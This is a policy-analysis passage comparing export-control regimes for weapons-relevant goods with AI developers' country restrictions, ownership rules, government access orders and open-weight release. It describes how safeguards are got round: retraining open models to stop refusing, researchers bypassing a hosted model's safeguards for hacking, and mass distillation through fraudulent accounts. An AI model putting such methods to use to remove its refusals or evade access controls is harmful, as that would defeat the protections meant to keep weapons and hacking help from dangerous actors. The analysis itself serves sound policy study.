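If the buyer is in India, the company can normally ship the fermenter without a license, which it could not have done before 2018. If the buyer is in Israel, the company must apply for a license, and officials will consider the stated use, the buyer's reliability and Israel's nonproliferation record. If the buyer is in Russia, officials will apply a policy of denial, with narrow exceptions such as cooperation on civilian space projects. The company would need a license for any of the three countries if it knew that the buyer was making a biological weapon.

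The table adds three more countries and two other kinds of export. "License" means that the exporter must apply, not that officials will refuse.

| Destination | Listed fermenter for a civilian buyer | Ordinary item known to be for nuclear weapons work | Non-public civilian reactor technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | No license | No license under this rule | Generally authorized |
| India | No license | License | Specific permission |
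| Israel | License, case by case | License | Specific permission |
| Pakistan | License, case by case | License | Specific permission |
| China | License, with an added national security review | License | Specific permission |
| Russia | License, normally refused | License | Specific permission |

### When end-use rules become country rules

The rules for Pakistan became stricter because officials did not trust what buyers said about themselves. After Pakistan's 1998 tests, the United States put organizations involved in nuclear and missile work on its Entity List, a register of foreign buyers that need special licenses. By November 2024 the list had more than 100 Pakistani entries. But those organizations, and front companies acting for them, had been seeking items that generally needed no license for export to Pakistan, including steel piping and electronics. A rule in the Federal Register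 (2024) therefore required licenses for six categories of such items, regardless of buyer or purpose.

An end-use control works only if the exporter can learn the end use. Once buyers got good at hiding it, the US government restricted exports by country instead, because the country is much harder to disguise. This also restricts legitimate buyers. Pakistan's power reactors at Chashma and Karachi are on the Entity List even though inspectors monitor them, and so is a Pakistani laboratory that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has designated for its own analytical work.

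### Did the regimes slow the spread of weapons?

The evidence suggests that export controls made weapons programs slower and more expensive but rarely stopped a determined government. In its own history, the Nuclear Suppliers Group admits that earlier rules had not prevented "one state party to the NPT" from running a secret program. That state, Iraq, bought unlisted dual-use equipment in the 1980s and used it to make items that suppliers would not sell. Pakistan had exploited a similar weakness in the 1970s by buying centrifuge parts from European firms. The Khan network later used workshops in countries with weak controls, including Malaysia, to supply Libya.

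Libya is also the best evidence for the opposing view. It bought thousands of centrifuge parts and even weapon design documents, but had not enriched uranium on any useful scale when it gave up the program in 2003. It lacked the industry to make missing parts and the specialists to put everything together. Export controls had forced it to rely on a slow and expensive black market.

In India, the controls seem to have hurt civilian energy more than the weapons program. By 2007, Indian power reactors were running well below capacity for lack of uranium, while the weapons program, which needs far less, continued. According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, almost all the licenses its members have refused concerned states with nuclear programs outside safeguards. That suggests that officials targeted the right countries, but it doesn't show how much difference the refusals made. No one can observe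 what would have happened without the controls, and the refused countries were often the ones that wanted weapons most.

### The objection that suppliers deny peaceful technology

Members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, have complained for decades that export controls keep peaceful technology from them. They cite Article IV of the NPT, which affirms an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and comparable articles in the biological and chemical weapons conventions. They argue that a country that has renounced a weapon and accepted inspections should not also need approval from a club of suppliers it had no part in. China supports much of this argument, although it belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 2021 it sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution against undue restrictions on peaceful uses, which passed despite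 opposition from the United States and most of its allies.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group acknowledges the complaint that it imposes rules on countries that didn't help write them. It replies that suppliers have a duty not to assist weapons programs, that few NPT members have ever been refused a listed item, and that most of the group's own members import nuclear technology and must give the same assurances as outsiders. The Australia Group said in a 2002 statement, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, that non-discriminatory licensing lets legitimate trade grow because sellers don't have to fear that they are helping someone build a weapon.

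The reply makes a strong case that states have a duty to control exports, since members of the chemical and biological weapons conventions could hardly keep their promise not to help with such weapons without checking what their companies sell. Its case that the controls are fair is weaker. A count of refusals leaves out buyers who never applied because they expected to be refused, and those who gave up because their applications took so long. The India exemption also undercut the claim that a common standard decides who may buy, because most developing countries had accepted stricter terms than India and received no special treatment in return.

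### Where the comparison with AI works

Export control regimes assess how dangerous an item is separately from deciding who may have it. A control list works roughly like a capability threshold, and a license resembles a decision about who may use a model and with which restrictions lifted. The lists already include some software, such as programs for DNA synthesizers that can design and build working genetic elements from digital sequence data. Part 742 requires a license for these programs but exempts Australia Group countries.

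The comparison also applies to indirect help. Imported uranium can free domestic uranium for weapons. Similarly, a model that takes over routine programming at a national laboratory could free scarce specialists for warhead design, even if it never answered a question about weapons. A developer that checks only the content of requests would miss this. In Libya, by contrast, parts were not enough without people who understood them, so a model that supplied expertise could weaken a barrier that export controls never had to maintain.

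Officials can specify a fermenter by its size in a control list, but a general-purpose model has no comparable measurement, and its contribution depends on the user's skills. A fermenter also goes to one address for one stated purpose, whereas a model may answer millions of people before anyone asks what they are doing. Unlike an equipment maker, an AI company can monitor a model on its own servers and cut off a user after the sale, but it loses this ability when it publishes the model's weights.

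AI developers also lack the information that licensing officials have. Governments exchange notices of refused sales and can consult intelligence about a buyer, while a developer mostly sees an account, a payment method and a series of questions. A developer under the same pressure as the officials who wrote the 2024 rule for Pakistan may find it easier to block the whole country than to assess individual laboratories there.

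Export law offers no precedent for how to treat a developer's own government. When an American company sells equipment to Los Alamos, nothing leaves the country, so the company needs no export license and no official has to decide whether the laboratory's work counts as a danger. The five nuclear-weapon states could all join the Nuclear Suppliers Group because its rules restrict their exports but not their own arsenals. An uplift threshold applies to a model before anyone at home or abroad has bought it, so a developer can't rely on the absence of an export to avoid deciding whether its own government's weapons programs count.

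## Do country restrictions on AI models list adversary weapons programs?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google list the countries where people may use their models. All three lists include six of the nine nuclear-armed states (the United States, Britain, France, India, Pakistan and Israel) and leave out China, Russia and North Korea. They also leave out Cuba and Belarus, which have no nuclear weapons of their own and which the United States has not recently accused over biological or chemical weapons. The lists follow American foreign policy more closely than they follow weapons programs, although the two overlap considerably.

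### Who is on the lists

None of these lists names a banned country. OpenAI's *Supported countries and territories* lists the places where developers can use its models, and OpenAI confirms that it doesn't publish a list of the places it excludes. Anthropic's policy also treats any unlisted country as unsupported, according to 72news.ru's *Создатель нейросети Claude запретил доступ компаниям из России* (2026). To find the excluded countries, you have to compare the lists with a list of UN members.

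OpenAI's country lists, including *ChatGPT Supported Countries*, omit eight UN members: Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria and Venezuela. Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* omits those eight and about a dozen more, including Afghanistan, Libya, Myanmar and Somalia. Google's list, which covers only its developer tools, omits Afghanistan and Myanmar but includes Venezuela. Google suggests that people in unlisted countries try its cloud service, so it may still sell to some customers there.

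The table shows the lists as they stood between April and June 2026. "Accused" refers to the State Department's compliance findings.

| State | Weapons status | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain, France | Nuclear-armed, recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Russia | Nuclear-armed, recognized; accused over biological and chemical weapons | No | No | No |
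| China | Nuclear-armed, recognized; US concerns about biological research | No | No | No |
| India, Pakistan, Israel | Nuclear-armed, never joined the treaty | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| North Korea | Nuclear-armed; accused of a biological program | No | No | No |
| Iran | No known nuclear weapons; accused over biological and chemical weapons | No | No | No |
| Syria | Accused over chemical weapons | No | No | No |
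| Myanmar | Accused of not declaring an old chemical program | Yes | No | No |
| Libya | Gave up its nuclear program in 2003 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Japan, South Korea, Saudi Arabia | No known weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Belarus, Cuba | Not among the accused | No | No | No |
| Venezuela | Not among the accused | No | No | Yes |

### Weapons, alliances or sanctions?

A list based on the Non-Proliferation Treaty would admit the five recognized nuclear-weapon states and exclude the other four nuclear-armed states. The companies' lists match it on only four of the nine: the United States, Britain, France and North Korea.

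American accusations about weapons programs match the lists better. Five of the eight states OpenAI excludes have a nuclear arsenal or face such an accusation. But the accusations don't explain why OpenAI excludes Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela while serving Myanmar, or why Anthropic excludes Libya while serving nuclear-armed Pakistan. The AI lists either exclude a country or don't, with no equivalent of the license requirements that US export rules set for Pakistan and Israel.

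The lists divide the nine nuclear-armed states almost perfectly by political alignment. The three missing states are all American rivals. Pakistan is harder to classify because it is close to China but has also been an American security partner for decades. The type of government matters less, since Vietnam and Laos, both one-party communist states, are on all three lists, as is Saudi Arabia.

Some exclusions follow from sanctions. The United States has broad embargoes on Cuba, Iran and North Korea, so American companies have little choice but to exclude them. OpenAI supports Ukraine "with certain exceptions", presumably the Russian-occupied regions under American embargo. But China is under no such embargo. Google's decision to serve Venezuela also shows that American companies can interpret the same sanctions differently.

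A company may keep excluding a country after sanctions end, as OpenAI did with Syria. In *Request to Review and Enable OpenAI Services Access for Users in Syria*, a user on OpenAI's forum pointed out that the US Treasury had announced the end of the trade embargo in December 2025. Syria was still missing from OpenAI's list the following June. The company may have seen other legal risks or been slow to update its web page.

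Anthropic's longer list of exclusions resembles the US arms embargo list. Most of the roughly 20 UN members that Anthropic excludes are under a US arms embargo, including the Central African Republic, Somalia and South Sudan. Governments impose arms embargoes over civil wars and human rights abuses as well as weapons programs, which would explain why countries with hardly any weapons industry are excluded. But Anthropic can't have simply copied the embargo list, because it serves Iraq and Lebanon, which are on it.

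### Censorship and commerce

China blocks many foreign websites and requires companies that offer chatbots to the public to register and follow its content rules. An American developer might therefore stay out of mainland China for reasons unrelated to weapons. But all three companies also exclude Hong Kong, which has a much more open internet and no comparable registration rule for chatbots.

A lack of customers is an even weaker explanation. China is one of the world's largest markets, while Google's list includes the uninhabited Heard Island and McDonald Islands. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times in 2025 that excluding Chinese-owned companies would cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

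However, companies can have a commercial reason to turn away customers who are also competitors. Anthropic gave this as one of its reasons when it tightened its rules.

### Anthropic's rule on owners

Until September 2025, a Chinese company could often use Claude through a subsidiary in a supported country. The Decoder cites a Financial Times report on a growing number of Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore that helped their owners get around controls on American technology. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the company's ban to organizations controlled by owners from unsupported regions, wherever those organizations operate. This includes any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those regions.

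"Indirectly" can make a difference. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a firm in Singapore, which owns 60% of a firm in Germany. The Chinese company's share of the German firm is

0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36

or 36%, which is less than half. But it controls the majority owner, so it can probably decide what the German firm does. Anthropic didn't explain in the announcement how it would calculate such a stake, but its broader wording about control suggests that the German firm would lose access.

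Anthropic gave four reasons:

- Companies under the control of authoritarian governments can face legal orders to share data or help intelligence services.
- They could use Claude to build products that end up serving "adversarial military and intelligence services".
- They could use it to improve their own models by distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers.
- They could then compete worldwide with technology companies in the United States and allied countries.

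These reasons do not include chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A Chinese warhead laboratory would fall under the second, but so would a military payroll office. The rule covers a country's whole economy, and a weapons program is only one of many things it could affect.

The first reason would also justify excluding other countries. The governments of Vietnam and Saudi Arabia can pressure local companies too, and American law can compel American companies to hand over data. Anthropic's rule makes more sense given the aim stated at the end of the announcement, that AI should "serve US and allied strategic interests". The company thus defends the restriction as siding with the US and its allies.

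An observer quoted by Daily Tribune (2025) called it the first formal, public prohibition of this kind by a major American AI company. A year later, Russian media reported a new ban on Russian companies, but Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) explained that the rule dated from 2025. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), which took effect on November 12 together with the regional policy, described most of its changes as clarifications.

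The regional policy covers employees of an excluded organization wherever they work, as well as access through cloud platforms and resellers. Citizenship alone doesn't disqualify anyone, according to the-geek.ru's *Anthropic не вводила новый запрет на Claude для россиян*. A Russian engineer in Berlin may therefore use Claude at an independent German company, but nobody at the Berlin office of a Moscow company may, whatever their citizenship. The rule is less clear for a company owned by a Russian citizen living in Germany, because 72news.ru describes the ban as covering firms owned by citizens of unsupported states as well as by organizations there.

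### What evasion shows

In September 2026 Anthropic accused seven Chinese AI laboratories of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. CNews' *Россиянам приготовиться. Claude массово блокирует пользователей за использование VPN* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reports that Anthropic said the companies used thousands of fraudulent accounts and networks of intermediaries. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, puts the number of exchanges with Claude at more than 151 million for Alibaba, more than 12.1 million in 14 days for DeepSeek, and more than 23 million from May to July for Moonshot AI, through 5,400 fake accounts. The Chinese government called the accusations unfounded, and China's regulator summoned all seven companies.

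If Moonshot's exchanges were spread evenly across its accounts, each account had about 4,300 over three months, or fewer than 50 a day. A busy programmer might use Claude that much, so many of these accounts would individually have looked like ordinary paying customers. This helps explain how a company could lose control of so much use in a country it doesn't serve.

These accusations support the view that model copying is an important reason for excluding China. They come from a company with a commercial interest in the dispute, but Anthropic had given copying as a reason a year earlier. Copying can't explain the exclusion of Cuba or Syria, which have no AI developers that compete with Anthropic.

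The companies have responded by looking beyond the user's stated location. From October 1, users in Hong Kong and Russia reported that Anthropic had closed their accounts, some after many months of use. Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* links the stricter approach partly to Anthropic's plans to go public. On November 20, OpenAI was due to start screening services that resell direct access to its models, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026).

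A weapons program would need far less access than a company training a rival model. A few dozen scientists asking questions would produce a tiny fraction of the traffic that Anthropic attributes to Moonshot, and their government could supply foreign companies and payment details to conceal who they are. Country restrictions are therefore probably better at stopping students, small businesses and ordinary scientists than the state programs a developer might worry about. The restrictions still have some value because they deny an excluded government an open contract, technical support and access to the most restricted models.

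### Washington's short-lived tiers

The US government tried to create a more detailed ranking in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The Commerce Department's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, sorted countries into three tiers for exports of advanced chips and the weights of the most capable models:

- The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 close partners, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. They could buy chips with few limits.
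- The middle tier covered most of the world, including India, Israel, Pakistan, Poland and Saudi Arabia. Each country faced a cap of roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, with exceptions for small orders and approved data center operators.
- The bottom tier covered countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, and exports to them were largely forbidden.

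The rule covered the weights of unpublished models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers could generally send these weights to companies based in top-tier countries but needed a license to send them elsewhere. The license requirement also depended on where a company's ultimate parent was based, much as Anthropic's ownership rule later did. Using a model from abroad did not by itself require a license if the model stayed on a server in the United States.

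Commerce officials justified the rule partly by the danger that advanced models could help people develop weapons of mass destruction. But they didn't sort countries into tiers by whether those countries had such weapons. Portugal, which has none, was in the same tier as nuclear-armed Pakistan. The top tier included both France, which has nuclear weapons, and Germany, which has renounced them.

The Trump administration announced on May 13, 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. It argued that the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. Unlike a company, which can leave a country off its list without explaining why, a government that publishes a ranking has to defend it to every country that ranks low.

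Officials promised a replacement but mostly made separate decisions about particular countries and products. They approved large chip sales to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia in November 2025, and in January 2026 they began to consider licenses for some advanced chips for China case by case. A Chinese company could then apply to buy American chips while Anthropic still refused to sell it a subscription. The clearest American restriction on models in 2026 was an order to a single company, and it did not distinguish between foreign countries.

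### Every foreign national

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, and gave Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to cut off every foreign national from both models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order applied inside and outside the United States, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

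The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone, including Americans. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular leading AI model. The order could apply in a San Francisco office because American export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export.

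The government's concern was hacking. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that researchers at Amazon bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic tested other models and found that several could do the same, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the order kept British and Japanese users from a capability that a Chinese model already offered.

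The order treated a British nurse the same as an Iranian weapons scientist, so it did not single out adversaries' weapons programs. It depended on nationality, while Anthropic's own rules depend on location and ownership. Under the order, a Russian engineer in Berlin would have lost Fable 5 along with her German colleagues.

The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic trained a new filter to block the technique. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

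### Who gets the most restricted models

The U.S. government first approved a set of American organizations for Mythos 5, on June 26, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for other domestic and foreign partners. The company had earlier planned a wider distribution. Anthropic said its defensive cybersecurity program, Project Glasswing, was expanding to about 150 more organizations in more than fifteen countries. The approval therefore put some American organizations ahead of foreign ones that the company already trusted.

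Officials also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). In September, Axios reported that OpenAI would give only a small group of testers the full cyber abilities of its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra. Google also restricted early access to Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced that month. It is unclear how OpenAI and Google divided this access among countries.

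The Next Web reported that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Astra before its release with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. Britain has a nuclear weapons program, but its government still got a version of the model that OpenAI withheld from most American companies.

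## What happens to state distinctions when model weights are published?

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer treat one state differently from another. OpenAI doesn't serve users in Iran, Russia or North Korea, but since August 2025 anyone there with a copy of its open-weight gpt-oss models has been able to run them. A developer deciding whether to publish weights therefore has to consider every state's weapons program, including those it would never accept as customers.

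### From download to weapons laboratory

Suppose a weapons institute in an excluded country wants help from an AI model. To use a hosted model, it needs an account and a way to hide its location, and the company can notice what it asks. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* points out that Anthropic could detect suspicious uses of Claude in biology partly because the model runs on a system the company oversees. With an open-weight model, the institute can proceed as follows:

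1. It downloads the weights or gets them from someone who has. A website can block a country, but a copy made in Germany works just as well.
2. It runs the model on its own computers, cut off from the internet if it likes. The developer never sees the questions.
3. It retrains the model to stop refusing. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), researcher Steph Guerra calls this "pretty trivial and low-cost" for the open models her team tested.
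4. If the developer finds out, it has no account to close. It can publish a safer version, but the institute keeps the old one.

For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded the Chinese model's weights from the sharing site Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers, without using Z.ai's own service. A Chinese laboratory could do the same with the US model gpt-oss.

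The hardware is affordable for almost any government. Park (2026), in *Kimi K3’s Cyber Capabilities Are Real*, gives the size of Kimi K3, a leading Chinese open model, as 2.8 trillion parameters. If each parameter takes up half a byte, a common compressed format, the model needs

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes

of memory, or 18 chips with 80 gigabytes each, plus some working space. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help at the right chokepoints. Chips may be one for training, since the American company Reflection AI used about 10,500 of them for one stage of training its open model Beam. But it is hard to keep 18 chips away from a government.

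A license can forbid certain uses of a model but can't prevent them. In November 2024, when Meta's terms for its open Llama models banned military and nuclear uses, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military chatbot on an early Llama model. Meta called the use unauthorized but couldn't take the model back. Days later, it made an exception to the ban for American national security agencies. The terms then formally favored one government, but they affected only users who chose to obey them.

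### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the published version refused unsafe requests, which matters little if users can remove the refusals. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) instead retrained gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's two models, to be as harmful as they could make it. They assumed an attacker who had AI expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not train such a model from scratch. That description fits a lone terrorist less well than it fits a government with good engineers but no leading AI company.

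The team first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without damaging its general abilities. They then trained it to answer specialist biology questions and search the web. For hacking, they trained it on 264 practice challenges from security competitions.

In biology, they compared the retrained model with OpenAI's closed model o3, with its refusals removed, and with three Chinese open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of four main tests and did worse on the other three. It was generally the strongest of the open models but fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On outside tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 and about 3 to 5 points better than the DeepSeek model with a web browser.

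Retraining barely improved the model's hacking ability. Every version scored below o3, and none got through any of the five simulated networks without hints. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level challenges. Wallace and colleagues note that well-resourced attackers could make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but would probably not risk doing so on a live system.

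OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group found that even the retrained gpt-oss-120b did not reach "High" capability, OpenAI's level for stronger protections, in biology and chemistry or in hacking. On most biology tests, another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss-120b. The comparison may understate what the Chinese models can do, because the team had not retrained them and their scores might also have improved.

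For biology, however, "High" means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The study therefore assumes a skilled attacker who retrains the model and a novice who uses it. A state program can do the retraining itself, and its biologists are not novices, so a model below "High" might still help them. For hacking, Wallace and colleagues expect most catastrophic harm to come from advanced attackers, who resemble a state much more than novices do.

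### Later studies compare one open model with another

Reflection AI is one of the companies with a Pentagon agreement for classified work, and it also published Beam for anyone to use. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam with 12 other open models and rates Beam's biological risk "Limited", meaning it adds nothing material to what comparable open models already offer.

Part of the evidence comes from a trial in which 20 people with no scientific education each had five hours to plan the laboratory reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, half of them using Beam and half using Kimi K3. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but 17 of the 20 scored zero, and a single Kimi user scored 56. Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The trial can't support that conclusion because it had no group working without AI, and one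 high score among ten novices could be material. The trial also included no experts.

Meta comes closer to covering state scientists. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on one of the company's open models, has separate categories for actors with low or moderate skill and for high-skill actors who might make high-impact biological weapons. Meta judged that publishing the model was unlikely to add catastrophic risk in either category because the model scored at or below similar open models. But this comparison would not show whether all of those models help a skilled team.

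These comparisons also have a baseline that rises with each release, so many small increases can add up without any one counting as material. OpenAI compared gpt-oss-120b with Chinese open models, and Meta and Reflection AI later compared their own models with gpt-oss-120b, among others. Wallace and colleagues warn about this cumulative effect and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk.

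Under this comparison, how much help an American company may give North Korean scientists by publishing a model depends on what Chinese companies have already published.

### Four months behind

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index of ability. On this index, the best open model was on average four months behind the best closed one from January to late May 2026. For each day, Epoch measured the gap back to the latest date when the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. When Epoch instead required the open model's estimated score to be higher than the leading model's, the average gap was six months.

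For example, Kimi K2.6, released on April 20, 2026, scored 151.6. That was above GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 18, 2025). On the stricter test, it was therefore at least five months behind at release.

The gap between closed and open models limits what country restrictions can achieve. Suppose two weapons programs are identical except that one has the best closed models and the other has only open models. If the gap stays at four months, the second program can do everything the first does four months later, with an equally capable model. Being excluded from hosted models would then delay it by at most about four months, which is little for a program that lasts years. It might even get more help, because it could use a retrained open model without the request screening applied to hosted models.

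The true gap between open and closed models may be larger. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests and that companies sometimes hold back their best models for selected partners. The gap also varies by subject. Epoch's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for hacking in October 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute found four to seven months in the summer, down from six to ten in earlier tests. Neither figure covers weapons work.

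### Open models from China

An American restriction by country is also much less effective because Chinese companies make most of the strongest open models. Eight of the 12 models that Reflection AI chose for comparison are Chinese, from Moonshot (the Kimi models), Z.ai (GLM), DeepSeek and Alibaba (Qwen). Chinese models came first on three of Reflection AI's four tests of biological knowledge, and Beam on the fourth.

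Chinese developers have published less evidence about weapons risk. According to CAISI, Z.ai reported no safeguard test results for GLM-5.2. Z.ai also published no safety framework for the model, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The nonprofit SaferAI found that the model refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks it was given. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models but less often than other Chinese ones.

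Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights with a technical report. According to TechInformed, American and British government testers had already found that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive hacking.

Reflection AI's comparison shows a similar pattern in biology. Meta's Muse Glimmer refused 77% of high-risk requests, Beam 65% and gpt-oss-120b 61%. The other models, including all eight Chinese models and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, refused at most 36%. But a weapons program that can remove refusals gains little from choosing a model that refuses less, so the models' abilities matter more for this purpose than their refusal rates.

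Some Americans want to control models by their country of origin. An article in Just Security proposes US standards for trustworthy models and predicts that no Chinese model would come close to meeting them. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* quotes Mark Zuckerberg's view that the United States and its allies should lead in open-source AI. These policies might change which models American companies use, but they wouldn't keep a foreign weapons program from downloading published weights.

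### Which programs gain most?

One argument for publishing weights is that they give little help to a state with its own experts and models. The United States and China both have leading AI companies, and their weapons laboratories employ people who know things no public model has learned. The Soviet Union built a huge biological program without AI. Information is also only a small part of the work, as Guerra points out, because an attacker still has to get materials and make, test and release the agent.

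This argument is convincing for routine questions but weaker for problems outside a team's specialty. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who thinks AI might also let experts cause destruction on a larger scale than before.

The opposing argument is that open weights matter most to poorer programs. A government under sanctions may have laboratories and loyal junior scientists but few specialists, and it can't easily hire foreign ones. PhD-level biologists averaged below 14% on SecureBio's test of advanced biology, while Reflection AI found that Kimi K3 scored 48%. Libya's failed nuclear program shows that a lack of specialists can hold back a government that has money and parts.

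The second argument is stronger on which programs gain more, because a model adds most where expertise is scarce, and a state with its own leading models has less need for others. But it doesn't establish how much any program gains, because the evidence consists of written tests, a trial with novices and historical analogy, none of which measures what a team of government scientists can do with an open model. A poor program may also lack the practical laboratory skill to use the model's answers.

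Weapons scientists are also a tiny share of the people in excluded countries. Open models are useful to doctors and vaccine researchers there, and to anyone whom a closed model wrongly refuses. CBS News reports that Hugging Face used open models to investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents after the safeguards on leading closed models blocked its work. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, urged policymakers in July 2026 not to prohibit open weights.

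### Leaving knowledge out

Before publishing a model, a developer can try to make it less dangerous by removing hazardous text from its training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), this sharply reduced the models' knowledge of biological threats, with little effect on their general knowledge. On fill-in-the-blank questions about these threats, the filtered models did no better than chance. They also withstood a good deal of retraining on hazardous text, but could still use such text when someone supplied it with the question.

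OpenAI's results were less encouraging. It reused an earlier model's filters for gpt-oss, which roughly halved the amount of several kinds of biology text in the training data. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. The results may differ because a model can still learn plenty from the remaining half.

Filtering a model's training data withholds the same knowledge from every state's scientists, whether American or Iranian. But a state program is the user best able to add that knowledge back to the model, because it has its own documents and experts. Filtering should therefore work better against novices than against governments.

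Filters outside the model are weaker still. The French developer Mistral published Shieldstral, a small model that screens text and images for harmful content, but a weapons institute can choose not to run it.

### Releasing in stages

Publishing a model's weights makes them available to every state. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service before it published the weights, and Park reports that the American and British assessment came out four days before the planned release on July 27, 2026. Such a period lets testers find problems while the developer can still change its mind, although four days leaves little time.

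*Beyond the Binary* (2026) finds no commonly adopted standard for when or how to release weights and argues for options between fully open and fully closed release. One such option would be to give the weights only to vetted institutions. A developer could then distinguish between states again, but the developer would have to decide which governments' laboratories to trust and rely on all of them to prevent the files from being copied.

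## Do governments test AI for any actor or for adversaries?

The US government's published tests of foreign AI mostly compare Chinese models with American ones. Britain's AI tests on weapons mostly measure how much a model helps people without expert training. No government has published a test of how much a model would help a rival state's weapons program. AI tests on nuclear weapons are the hardest to make neutral, because only states with nuclear weapons know enough to grade the answers.

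A government can focus its tests on adversaries in two ways. It may test a model because a company in a rival state made it, or it may test any model, including domestic ones, to see whether it would help a rival state's weapons scientists. Suppose American officials are worried about North Korean biological weapons. They could test a Chinese model to learn how capable it is, but to learn whether AI would help North Korea's scientists, they would have to test every model those scientists could get, including American ones, on the tasks they can't yet do. An actor-neutral test would specify the user's training, money and time, but not nationality.

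### How the American center's mission changed

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In an October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security, President Biden told the institute to test companies' models, with the companies' consent, for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking, biology and chemistry, and gave nuclear and radiological tests to the Energy Department. The memorandum was openly meant to keep the United States ahead of its rivals, but its testing instructions concerned what a model could do, regardless of who used it.

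LatestLY's *US Lawmakers Urge AI Safety Institute to Counter China's Growing AI Threat* describes a May 2025 letter from the leaders of the House committee on China to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. They asked him to have the AI Safety Institute evaluate the most advanced Chinese models and compare them with American ones, partly to avoid "strategic surprise". Within days Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to assess "U.S. and adversary" AI systems. The timing doesn't prove that the letter caused the change.

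The center now has a third name because a presidential order of September 2026 told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (TechRadar, *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists current duties that combine the two approaches. The center leads unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", with no user specified. It also looks for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, and helps ensure American "dominance" of international standards. Another government would struggle to accept the center as a neutral referee because of that last duty.

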